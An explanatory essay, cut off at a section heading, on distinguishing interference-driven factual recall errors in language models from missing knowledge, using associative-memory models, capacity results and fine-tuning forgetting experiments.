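# Telling interference-driven recall errors apart from missing knowledge in language models

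## Four explanations of a wrong factual answer

Large language models answer many factual questions from parametric memory, which is whatever a model can produce from its weights alone, without documents or tools. The weights are billions of internal numbers adjusted during training to fit a huge body of text. When these answers are wrong, researchers call them hallucinations and mostly count them together. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers from five major conferences and found that most report a single undifferentiated error rate. This makes the errors harder to fix, because the same wrong answer can have quite different causes.

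Suppose a user asks a language model for the city where a little-known chemist was born. The chemist was born in Ghent, but the model answers Antwerp. The correct fact links an entity (the chemist) and a relation ("born in") to an answer (Ghent).

If a model wrongly names Antwerp as a Belgian's birthplace, the error could have any of four explanations. In absent storage, training never left a usable trace of the fact in the weights. In crosstalk, also called interference, the trace exists, but unwanted signal from other stored facts swamps it. In a cue mismatch, the question differs too much from the form in which the model learned the fact to activate the trace. In learned guessing, training instilled a habit of giving a plausible city whenever the right one is unavailable. Antwerp fits all four. Because it is the largest city in Flanders, it is a sensible guess, and it is also the birthplace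 of many other Belgians whose stored facts could leak into the answer.

### From a prompt to a city

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The program around the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The same process answers questions. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" should get a high probability, and after the program appends it, "Darwin" should too.

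The network computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose that for the chemist only three cities matter, with scores of 5.0 for Antwerp, 4.5 for Ghent and 3.0 for Brussels. Their probabilities are then about 57%, 35% and 8%. The margin is the score of the correct answer, Ghent, minus the score of its strongest competitor, Antwerp, which is 4.5 − 5.0 = −0.5.

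The model's answer depends on how the program picks each token. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) defines greedy decoding as always taking the most probable token. Under greedy decoding, the model answers Antwerp every time. Under sampling, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities, it answers Ghent about one time in three. A single greedy answer therefore doesn't show whether Ghent was a close second or very improbable.

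### The route through the layers

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers (a vector), for each position in the text. It does this by adding to the hidden state it receives. Attention sublayers bring in information from earlier positions, and MLP sublayers (small networks within the layer) process each position separately. The model computes scores for the next token from the final hidden state at the last position.

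Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how facts travel through this stack in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, by switching off parts of the computation and watching the prediction change. The route they found has three steps:

1. In the early layers, the hidden state at the last token of the entity's name fills up with related material. When the researchers translated that state into vocabulary, close to half of its top fifty tokens were words that Wikipedia uses in connection with the entity. Switching off the early MLP sublayers cut this share by about 88%.
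2. Attention carries the relation to the last position of the prompt, and then the entity's information. Blocking attention to the entity's name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%.
3. Later attention layers extract the answer. In the entity's own hidden state the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, and the attention update moved it to first place.

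For the chemist, the model would add attributes such as "chemistry", "Belgium" and possibly "Ghent" to its representation of the name. Information from the words "born in" would move to the end of the prompt, where later layers would use it to retrieve a city.

Recall usually follows this route, but not always. Geva and colleagues studied only questions that the models answered correctly, and they saw the extraction step in about 70% of them. The route also varies between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that in models based on Qwen, the earliest attention layers contribute more to recall than the MLP layers do.

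*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) describes the last step, extraction, as a sum of separate contributions to the final scores, some tied to the entity and some to the relation. Certain attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention sublayer) raise the scores of the entity's attributes whatever the question is, so they sometimes promote irrelevant ones. Even in correct recall, the right answer has to outscore many other candidates.

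### Why stored facts overlap

A hidden state with 1,000 numbers has room for exactly 1,000 directions at right angles to each other. A model has to represent far more items than that, and one way to do so is to let the directions overlap. This is superposition: storing more items than there are dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, watched it happen in very small networks. They gave a network five features to represent in two dimensions. When the features often occurred together, the network represented two of them and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, it kept all five and spread them out as a pentagon:

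```
              A
              |
   E          |          B
     `-.      |      .-'
        `-.   |   .-'
           `-.|.-'
             / \
            /   \
           /     \
          D       C
```

Neighbouring arrows stand 72 degrees apart. Put in a pure A, measure how much of each feature is present, and A registers 1.00, as it should. But B and E each register 0.31, although neither is there. That 0.31 is crosstalk. (C and D register −0.81, which is harmless if the next step sets negative values to zero.)

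The problem is less severe than a two-dimensional example suggests, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A large model can therefore store a great many items with only slight overlaps, and later steps can filter out weak false signals. Errors become more likely when many slight overlaps add up or when two directions are unusually close. Elhage and colleagues studied toy networks and called it "very unclear" how much carries over to real ones.

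For facts, the most important direction is the key, the internal vector that represents the entity and is used to look up its stored answers. Two Belgian chemists with similar names probably have similar keys, so looking up one partly activates the answers stored for the other, which is called between-entity crosstalk. If the chemist studied in Antwerp, the error could instead be within-entity crosstalk, in which the stored city of study interferes with recall of the city of birth.

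### Four faults and their repairs

With absent storage, the weights contain no link from the chemist's name to Ghent. The training text either never mentioned the birthplace or mentioned it too rarely for the model to learn it. Rewording the question cannot help. The information has to come from more training or from retrieval augmentation, which searches for documents and adds them to the prompt. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that developers use larger models or wider training data.

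Under crosstalk, the model has stored the link to Ghent, and the lookup returns some signal for it, but overlapping facts together return a stronger signal for Antwerp. Strengthening the link to Ghent, reducing the overlap between keys or weakening the signal for Antwerp would repair the error. Changes to training can also help prevent it. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught models new facts by fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller dataset. Accuracy on old facts that the models had reliably answered fell by about 15 percentage points, but by only about 2 points when they penalised the model for drifting from its earlier output probabilities. In their account, learning that the made-up town of Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap between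 the two keys.

In a cue mismatch, the trace is intact and possibly strong, but the question does not activate it. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that can name the Boardwalk club as the place where Oasis first played, but cannot name the band when the question starts from the club. Similarly, the chemist's link might run only from Ghent to the chemist if the training text only ever listed the chemist among the city's famous people. This kind of error can be fixed without new information, by asking a better question, giving the model room to reason before answering, or training it further so that it can reach the stored fact from more directions.

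Learned guessing is stored elsewhere in the weights, in whichever ones make the model give a typical answer instead of "I don't know" when a lookup finds nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute this guessing to training and grading that reward guesses over admissions of uncertainty. Changing those rewards could make the model say "I don't know" instead of "Antwerp", but it would not supply the correct answer, "Ghent".

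Some evidence suggests that different errors respond to different repairs. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three models each question six times. They treated the answer as missing if it never appeared, and as present if it appeared all six times. They then altered the prompts until the models also got some of the "present" questions wrong. A plain instruction to be factual and precise corrected between 9% and 51% of those errors, depending on the model and set-up, compared with 1% to 3% of the errors with missing answers. The gap is large, but the design inflates it a little, because the researchers had selected the "present" errors for being caused by a change of prompt, which made them more likely to be corrected by another.

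### Stored, not produced, outscored

Three claims about the chemist are easy to confuse. The weakest is that the weights store the link to Ghent. A stronger claim is that the weights store the link but the model still fails to produce it. The strongest is that the weights store the link but crosstalk from another stored fact makes the model rank a competing answer above Ghent.

Showing that the fact is stored takes only one condition in which the model produces Ghent from its own weights, as long as luck can be ruled out. Calderon and colleagues, for example, give the model the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, and count the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable responses are right. Luck matters for the chemist because anyone guessing among Belgian cities will hit Ghent fairly often. Showing that a fact is *not* stored is much harder because, as Kim and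 colleagues point out, an outside observer cannot tell an absent fact from one that is present but unretrievable. Trying more paraphrases can move an error from "apparently absent" to "accessible", but not the reverse.

A wrong answer counts as a recall failure if the model fails the question but another test shows that the same weights store the fact, whether or not a competing answer caused the error. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a model had answered correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterwards. A prompt with four worked examples recovered 90% of the answers, so most of the facts had survived. In 77% of the cases, the problem was the format or wordiness of the output, not a rival entity displacing the right one.

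The claim about crosstalk needs still more evidence. It requires showing that Ghent has a raised score of its own and that Antwerp's lead comes from some other stored fact, so that weakening that fact or reducing its overlap with the chemist's key would make the model output Ghent. A negative margin is not enough, because Antwerp has a higher score than Ghent whenever greedy decoding outputs Antwerp. That is true under all four explanations, including the one in which the model never stored Ghent.

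Evidence of interference does not always establish whether the model still stores the correct answer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, discuss a model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. To detect such errors, they block attention to the person's name and measure how far the output probabilities shift. A large shift shows that the wrong answer draws on associations with the person, which looks very much like within-entity crosstalk, but it does not show that the model has also stored Honolulu. Kaplan and colleagues varied the overlap directly and found that forgetting rose with it, but they allow that interference may have damaged the recall of the old facts without erasing them.

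### How the causes mix

A model can store a fact more or less strongly. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) separates facts that a model's memory does not cover from facts that it covers but stores too lossily to recall. Crosstalk can easily overwhelm such a weak trace. Suppose the trace adds 1 point to Ghent's score, while overlapping facts add 1.5 to Antwerp's, so the model wrongly answers Antwerp. If the training text had mentioned the chemist often enough for the trace to add 6 points, the model would have answered Ghent despite the same crosstalk. Either a stronger trace or less crosstalk would have prevented the error, so it makes little sense to ask which one was the real cause. Simhi and colleagues describe knowledge as a spectrum for much the same reason, and they studied only its two ends, leaving out questions that a model answers correctly only some of the time. Questions about little-known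 chemists may well fall in that middle range.

When crosstalk is at its worst, the model's output looks like a mixture of answers. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with too few dimensions for its facts. At one of the sizes they tried, the correct answer typically still ranked third out of 4,096 when the model answered wrongly. They have not tested whether pretrained language models fail in the same way.

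A guess can also follow a failed lookup. The chemist's key may return no clear answer, because of crosstalk or because the question does not fit, and the model, which habitually answers anyway, then guesses a common Belgian city. Training it to abstain would remove the wrong answer but make Ghent no easier to retrieve. The distinction between a guess and crosstalk is also unclear, because the model presumably guesses a typical Belgian birthplace from the same stored facts about Belgians that produce the crosstalk.

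The likely explanation depends partly on how well known the entity is. Cheang and colleagues sorted people and other subjects by their Wikipedia page views. In the least-viewed group, 94% of one model's responses were errors that depended on the subject's name less than the average correct answer did, and 1% were errors with a stronger dependence. In the most-viewed group, the figures were 34% and 14%. For a wrong answer about an obscure chemist, then, the first explanation to consider is that the model hasn't stored the fact or is guessing. The weak dependence is not conclusive, because a failed lookup followed by a guess could also produce an answer that depends only weakly on the chemist's name.

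## What associative-memory theory predicts about errors

An associative memory takes a key and returns an answer. The simplest version, which goes back to work by Teuvo Kohonen and others in 1972, stores everything in a single matrix. Researchers now use it as a model of factual recall because parts of a transformer seem to work similarly. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues), for example, treats one of the two weight matrices in each MLP sublayer as such a memory. A language model is much more complicated, but the simple version shows exactly how a stored fact, a missing fact and a guess would each affect the score of Ghent.

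### Adding facts together

Suppose that the memory holds only birthplaces. Each person has a key *k* and each city has an answer vector *a*. All these vectors have *d* dimensions and length 1. Multiplying every number in a city's vector by every number in a person's key gives a *d* × *d* matrix that links the two. To store many links, the memory adds their matrices together, each multiplied by a strength *s* that is larger for facts that training has reinforced more:

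```
W = s₁a₁k₁ᵀ + s₂a₂k₂ᵀ + … + sₙaₙkₙᵀ
```

Looking up a person means multiplying *W* by that person's key, *q*:

```
Wq = s₁(k₁·q)a₁ + s₂(k₂·q)a₂ + … + sₙ(kₙ·q)aₙ
```

The product *k*·*q* measures the overlap between two keys. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. A lookup returns a blend of all the stored answers, each weighted by its strength times the overlap between its key and *q*. If the first fact is the chemist's own, its overlap is 1 and it contributes *s*₁*a*₁, the true signal. The rest of the sum is crosstalk. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the same split for a memory whose facts all have equal strength.

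A city's score is the overlap between its answer vector and this blend. If the cities' vectors are at right angles to one another, only facts with the answer Ghent add to Ghent's score. Suppose there is one competitor, a person born in Antwerp whose key resembles the chemist's. The margin is then

```
margin = strength of Ghent fact − (strength of Antwerp fact × overlap of the two keys)
```

The memory gives the wrong answer when the margin is negative, which happens when the overlap exceeds the ratio of the fact's strength to its competitor's. A fact with 40% of its competitor's strength is recalled correctly at an overlap of 0.3 but not at 0.5. Kaplan and colleagues, whose fine-tuning experiments linked forgetting to overlap, derive a related rule in which a larger margin and more dimensions protect old facts.

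Unrelated keys barely overlap. Two random directions in *d* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*d*, or 0.03 when *d* is 1,000, and the overlap is negative as often as positive. An overlap of 0.5 essentially never arises by chance with that many dimensions, so a single strong competitor has to be an entity that the model represents similarly.

### Ghent against Antwerp

Say that the chemist's link to Ghent has a strength of 0.4, because the training text rarely mentions it. A better-known chemist with a similar name was born in Antwerp. That link has a strength of 1.0, and the two keys overlap by 0.6. Ghent then scores 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, Antwerp scores 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.6, and another 98 cities score 0. Before applying softmax, multiply all the scores by 10, an arbitrary factor that sets how sharply the model prefers the leading answer:

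```
Antwerp:  e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁴ + 98)  =  403 / 556  ≈  73%
Ghent:    e⁴ / (e⁶ + e⁴ + 98)  =   55 / 556  ≈  10%
```

If training never stored the link to Ghent, Ghent scores 0 like the 98 others. Antwerp then gets about 80% and Ghent 0.2%. The model gives the same wrong answer in both cases, with similar confidence. But when the link exists, its residual signal makes Ghent about 50 times as probable.

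After the better-known chemist's fact is deleted from the memory, Ghent rises to about 36% if the link to it exists, with every other city below 1%. If the link does not exist, all 100 cities tie at 1%.

### A guess that ignores the name

So far the wrong answer has come from another person's fact. Learned guessing needs an extra term, a bonus *g* that depends on the relation ("born in") but not on the entity:

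```
score of a city = 10 × (sum of strength × overlap) + g(city)
```

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) showed in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that ordinary training can produce such a term before the model learns any facts. They trained a very small attention model on made-up facts about 16 entities and 4 relations, with 8 possible answers for each relation. Partway through, the model had learned which eight answers belonged to each relation and spread its probability over them, ignoring the entity. A model at this stage would answer a question about the capital of France with the capital of a random country. The model learned the individual facts after this stage, which Nichani and colleagues call "hallucination". They proved, for a simplified model, that the stage occurs when entities greatly outnumber relations.

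Suppose that the guessing bonus gives Antwerp 6 points, exactly as many as crosstalk gave it before, and that the other chemist's key no longer overlaps with this one's. There are then four cases:

| Link to Ghent | Source of Antwerp's score | Antwerp / Ghent | Antwerp / Ghent after deleting the other chemist's fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Crosstalk | 73% / 10% | 0.7% / 36% |
| Absent | Crosstalk | 80% / 0.2% | 1% / 1% |
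| Stored | Guessing | 73% / 10% | 73% / 10% |
| Absent | Guessing | 80% / 0.2% | 80% / 0.2% |

Ghent's initial probability depends only on whether the memory stores the link. Whether Antwerp's probability changes after the deletion depends only on where its score came from. An experimenter needs both measurements to tell the four cases apart.

A raised probability for Ghent could also come from guessing. Ghent is a large city like Antwerp, so a habit of guessing large cities might give it 4 points alongside Antwerp's 6. The model would then put Ghent at 10% for every Belgian, even if it had stored nothing about the chemist. The useful measure is how far Ghent's score for the chemist exceeds its score for similar Belgians born elsewhere.

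### How many facts fit

If its keys were all at right angles, the memory could hold the birthplaces of only *d* people. Nichani and colleagues proved that with random keys and answer vectors, the number of facts a linear memory can hold is proportional to its number of weights, *d*², up to logarithmic factors. They proved similar results for an MLP and a one-layer transformer.

Barnfield and colleagues found the exact limit for the linear memory. Their reasoning starts from *n* facts that each have their own answer, so that the answer vectors overlap as well as the keys. An unrelated fact then changes a wrong answer's score by about 1/√*d* × 1/√*d* = 1/*d*, in a random direction, and *n* such changes typically add up to √*n*/*d*. The true signal is about 1. A particular wrong answer rarely comes close to that, but the right answer has to beat all of them, and the highest of *n* random scores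 is about √(2 ln *n*) times the typical size. Setting that highest score equal to 1 gives

```
d² = 2n ln n
```

Some matrix almost certainly recovers every fact when *d*² is clearly above this value, and no matrix does when it is clearly below. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) reached the same limit in *Factual recall in linear associative memories* using different methods, drawn from statistical physics.

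In 1,000 dimensions the formula gives roughly 46,000 facts, compared with 1,000 for keys at right angles. Simulated memories of moderate size hold somewhat more than the formula predicts, because it becomes accurate only slowly as *d* grows. The plain sum of matrices is less efficient, and Barnfield and colleagues could guarantee full recovery only up to about 13,000 facts. It still recovers the typical fact well beyond that point, but a few facts fail because their overlaps are unusually unfavourable. In a nearly full memory, some errors therefore affect facts that are no rarer or weaker than the ones around them.

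Training finds better matrices than the plain sum. Giorlandino and colleagues found that a trained memory leaves the scores of wrong answers roughly what they would be by chance, and raises the score of each right answer to just above the highest wrong score. Correct answers in a nearly full memory should therefore have thin margins, so a slightly different question or a little more training might turn one into an error.

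Beyond the limit, the right answer still ranks much higher than chance would place it. Barnfield and colleagues give an approximate formula for its rank in the plain-sum memory. With 100,000 facts in 1,000 dimensions, the typical right answer outscores 99.9% of the others, but about 80 wrong answers still rank above it, so inspecting only the top five candidates would miss it. Crosstalk from one similar entity leaves the right answer in second place, while many small overlaps can push it much further down. In the overloaded transformer of Ravfogel and colleagues, the right answer typically ranked third, which is much closer to the one-competitor case.

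Real networks have two ways of reducing crosstalk that the linear memory lacks. One is nonlinearity. In the MLP memory that Nichani and colleagues constructed, each fact contributes in proportion to a power of its overlap. Squaring is already enough to correct the error in the chemist example, because it shrinks the competitor's contribution from 0.6 to 0.36, below Ghent's 0.4. Squaring helps much less with near-duplicates, since it only reduces 0.95 to 0.90.

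The other is that training can move the keys. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained one-layer transformers on sets of 45 to 49,920 random facts and searched for the smallest width (number of dimensions) at which a model got every fact right. That width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so capacity grew exponentially with width. Ravfogel and colleagues had fitted a similar curve. The conditions were favorable, because training could repeat each fact up to 40,000 times and every additional entity brought its own trainable vector. Even so, *d*² = 2*n* ln *n* clearly cannot be used to estimate how many facts a language model holds.

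### What each explanation predicts

Cue mismatch also appears in the equations, as an overlap below 1 between the key that the question produces and the key under which training stored the fact. Suppose the link to Ghent has a full strength of 1.0, but the question's key overlaps with the stored one by only 0.2, and a guessing habit gives Antwerp 6 points. Ghent gets about 1.5%. A question with an overlap of 1 raises this to 98%, even though the guessing habit is unchanged.

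The four explanations then make the following predictions:

| Explanation | Ghent's score for this chemist | Does the wrong city depend on the entity? | After removing the competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent storage | No higher than for similar Belgians | Yes if it comes from crosstalk, no if it is a guess | Another wrong city |
| Crosstalk | Higher than for similar Belgians, often a close second | Yes, it changes with the entity's nearest neighbours | Ghent |
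| Cue mismatch | Slightly higher, until a better question raises it | Either | Ghent, if enough signal remains |
| Learned guessing | Higher only if the model also stores the link | No, most Belgians get the same city | No change from deleting a stored fact; without the guessing bonus, Ghent only if the model stores it |

The predictions about removal are less clear-cut in practice. The worked example sets the scores of the 98 other cities to exactly 0, so any trace of Ghent ranks first once Antwerp is gone. In a real network those scores would vary. If they vary by about 0.1, the highest of the 98 is typically about 0.25. A trace of 0.4 still exceeds that, but a trace of 0.1 usually doesn't. If Ghent appears after the removal, the model probably stored it, unless Ghent was just the next most popular guess. If Ghent doesn't appear, the trace may be weak or absent.

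The prediction that interference errors depend on the entity is the hardest to use, because guesses can depend on it too. A model can guess a Flemish city from a Flemish-looking surname without having stored anything about that person. In the equations, such a guess looks almost the same as crosstalk because stored facts about many people with similar names each contribute a little through overlapping keys. The guessing term is cleanly separate from crosstalk only when it doesn't depend on the name at all.

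### Overlap in real models

Crosstalk of this kind requires overlapping keys, and keys do overlap in actual language models. Hu and colleagues studied model editing, in which researchers change a fact by adding a matrix to the weights, much as the linear memory adds a link. They derived that each edit shifts every other stored answer in proportion to the overlap between that answer's key and the edited fact's key, after a rescaling that corrects for correlations among the keys. They measured this overlap among 128 stored facts in models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families.

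Keys overlapped in every layer of every model. Most overlaps were close to zero, and the keys in larger models were closer to being at right angles, but a few pairs overlapped far more than the rest. In the first layer of four models, the keys for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had an overlap above 0.95, and in GPT-J it was 1.00. Changing Mayakovsky's native language to French in that layer would make the model give French for Bukovsky too. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had an overlap of 1.00 in GPT-J.

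Hu and colleagues suggest that such pairs are closely related in meaning, but they may overlap simply because the names in each pair end in the same characters. In the first layer, a model has had little chance to combine the end of a name with what comes before it. Overlaps in later layers are probably more relevant to recall. The study also concerns deliberate edits, so it shows that one fact can disturb another through a shared key, but not that this causes errors in an unedited model.

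Overlap affects the connections between internal features as well as the features themselves. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), Olah, Turner and Conerly trained a small network to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and reproduce them. Each feature should connect only to itself, but the network also learned many connections between unrelated features, called interference weights, which did not improve its performance. The useful connections matched those in a second copy trained from a different random start, but the interference weights did not.

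Olah and colleagues point to similar patterns in an earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer language model, which suggests that interference weights occur outside toy networks. They describe all this as very preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in it. Interference weights would also be hard to identify in a large model. In a more elaborate toy network, useful and useless connections overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not separate them.

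Comparing two language models trained on the same text from different random initializations could help identify the causes of factual errors. Wrong answers that result from chance overlaps between keys should differ between the models, while popular guesses should recur. Crosstalk between people with similar names would probably recur too, because both models would give those people similar keys.

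### Model size and topic frequency

The largest test of these ideas on real models used scholarly references. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated checker compared the resulting 8,913 references with bibliographic databases, and each reference received a quality score for accuracy and relevance. In 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), quality followed an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

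```
quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19)
```

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, and *S* is the number of published works on the topic, a stand-in for how often the training text covers it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The curve explains 60% of the variance in quality. Model size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. Within each of the four model families, the curve explains 74% to 94%, although two of those fits use only three models each. By these coefficients, a tenfold increase in model size improves quality about as much as a 1,600-fold increase in published works.

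Smith and colleagues explain the curve in terms of signal and crosstalk. More frequent facts have a stronger signal. Larger models have more dimensions, so overlaps are typically smaller and there is less crosstalk. Recall succeeds when the signal exceeds the crosstalk. It therefore depends on the ratio of the two, and taking the logarithm of that ratio turns the effects of size and frequency into a sum. They describe this as a "latent signal-to-noise model rather than a derivation". It depends on three assumed power laws that they cannot check separately with their data, and they chose the sigmoid because it is a convenient curve with a floor and a ceiling.

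A similar curve could appear without any crosstalk. Suppose a model stores each reference either perfectly or not at all, and the chance of storing it rises with the number of mentions and the size of the model. Average quality would still rise smoothly with both. Nichani and colleagues analysed a similar case, in which a few facts are very common and most are rare. A memory with limited space can keep the most common facts and drop the rest, and its average loss then falls smoothly as the memory grows.

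Frequency also affects how much a model stores. Basareh and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, in which models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact but only 1 bit after 100. More mentions therefore make a fact more likely to enter the weights and also strengthen its trace once stored. Smith and colleagues observe only the combined effect. They also acknowledge a problem with their frequency measure, *S*. A topic with more published works has more distinct facts to store, so *S* combines the strength of each signal with the number of possible competitors.

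The individual errors offer some evidence of whether interference or missing knowledge caused them, but it is inconclusive. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used the surname Smith in all 24 topics. These look like guesses from a template. Somewhat larger models often named a real paper but got the year or journal wrong, which could be crosstalk or a guess that filled a gap in knowledge. Among correct references, the median citation count was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405B base model. The larger model may have less crosstalk, or it may have stored more obscure papers.

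The tests in the table of predictions could not be used in this experiment either. The prompt asked for any ten references on a topic, so when the model invented one, there was no single correct answer whose rank or margin could be measured.

Part of the difficulty lies in relying on overall accuracy, as a theorem in *The Cost of Compression* makes clear. It gives the lowest possible error rate for a memory trained on *M* out of *N* unrelated facts, each with *K* possible answers:

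```
error ≥ (M/N) × δ + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)
```

The symbol δ stands for the lowest achievable error rate on the facts in the training data, given the number of bits available for each fact. If each question has ten possible answers, a model that was trained on half of the facts, stores them perfectly and guesses the rest is wrong 45% of the time. The best possible model trained on all of the facts has the same error rate if it has about 0.9 bits per fact instead of the 3.3 that perfect recall requires. The first model's errors all come from facts absent from its training data, while the second's all come from weak traces. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter has to know which facts were in the training data and measure the error rate on those separately.

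## Training experiments where the stored facts are known

A deployed language model is trained on trillions of words, which its developer rarely publishes. Even with the full text, a researcher asking about the chemist from Ghent would have to find every mention of the chemist, in every wording and language, and still would not know whether the weights had stored the fact. It is much easier to train a model on invented facts. No earlier text can contain the birthplace of a made-up person, and the experimenter decides how often it appears in the training text. Other made-up people, who are left out of training, provide a comparison.

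In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on synthetic biographies. One describes James Frida Zhu, who comes from Shanghai, has a degree in statistics and works for a company called Global Dynamics. A program drew each person's six attributes at random, so the model could not infer one fact from another. The program also phrased each fact in many ways. The researchers tested each person with phrasings that the model had not seen for that person, so a model that had only memorised sentences would fail.

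The researchers also worked out how well a model could do without storing anything about individuals. Such a model could learn which cities occur as birthplaces, but not who comes from where. If there were 200 equally common cities, it would do best to give each a probability of 0.5%. Its loss, the usual measure of error in training, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct answer. In this example, that is −ln 0.005, or about 5.3. A model with a lower average loss must have stored something about individual people. A higher loss means the model puts too much probability on wrong cities.

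With this design, researchers know which facts the model has read, but not which ones its weights still store after more training. If the model answers a question correctly and gets it wrong after more training, it may have lost the fact, or it may still store the fact but fail to recall it.

### New facts damage old ones

Zucchet and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model on biographies of 64,000 people and then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new people. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing old biographies back into the training data helped restore recall but did not prevent the initial drop.

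Fine-tuning alone does not explain the collapse. When the researchers fine-tuned a similar model on people it had read about but recalled poorly, its accuracy on them rose from about 50% to nearly 70%, with no sudden drop. In the collapsing model, attention patterns hardly changed, and a small network without any attention layers behaved the same way, so the damage is probably in the MLP layers. The damage was incomplete, since the model still answered some old questions correctly when its loss had risen almost to the level of a model that stores nothing about individuals.

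The effect also occurs with real facts. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites controlled studies in which fine-tuning on facts unknown to a model led to more false statements in short answers, long texts and instruction data. Kaplan and colleagues studied the effect in three pretrained models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used repeated prompting to find facts that a model always got right and facts that it never got right. They then trained the model on 8,000 of each and tested it on other facts that it had always got right. In the smallest model, accuracy on these old facts fell from 93% to 78% as the model learned the new ones. When the training data contained no new facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

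### Invented towns and random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for this forgetting. On the behavioural account, fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts teaches the model to guess when it doesn't know the answer, so the damage should be the same whatever the new entities are called. On the capacity account, the model runs out of room and new facts displace old ones, so the damage should be widespread and grow with the number of new facts. On the overlap account, new facts disturb old facts with similar keys, so the damage should depend on how closely the new entities resemble familiar ones.

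To separate the three, they taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model which country each invented place is in. Some sets used names that recombined pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others used random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The question, the possible countries and the training procedure were the same for both kinds of name, and the number of new facts ranged from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The model learned all the new facts in every condition.

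With a million name-like places, accuracy on old facts fell by 39 percentage points, while with identifiers it fell by 0 to 4 points at every scale. Replacing the real countries used as answers with invented names or random labels made little difference. Accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with a million name-like places and by about 4 points with a million identifiers.

The behavioural account cannot explain this gap, because the two kinds of place were equally unfamiliar and the model had to answer every question about both. It could explain at most the few points the model lost with identifiers. A simple capacity account does not explain the gap either, since a million facts about identifiers did so little harm.

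The facts in this experiment used only a small part of the model's capacity, however. With about 200 countries to choose from, each fact takes less than 8 bits, so a million facts take less than 8 million bits. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, a model of this size could hold about 3 billion bits. Serious forgetting can evidently occur well below capacity, but new facts might still displace old ones in a model that is nearly full.

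Identifiers also differ from place names in ways other than overlap. They all begin with "Loc_", for example, which might let the model handle them separately. Kaplan and colleagues therefore made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar each set's hidden states were to those of real cities, using the cosine, which is the overlap between two vectors after scaling both to length 1. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts from each set:

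| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Invented names, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Invented names, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Invented names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Forgetting rises consistently with similarity across the four conditions, which is hard to explain by special treatment of identifiers. The increase is not proportional, however. Identifiers cause very little forgetting despite a similarity of 0.45, perhaps because all hidden states in the model share a large component. The order of the conditions is more informative than the raw similarities.

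### What changes inside the model

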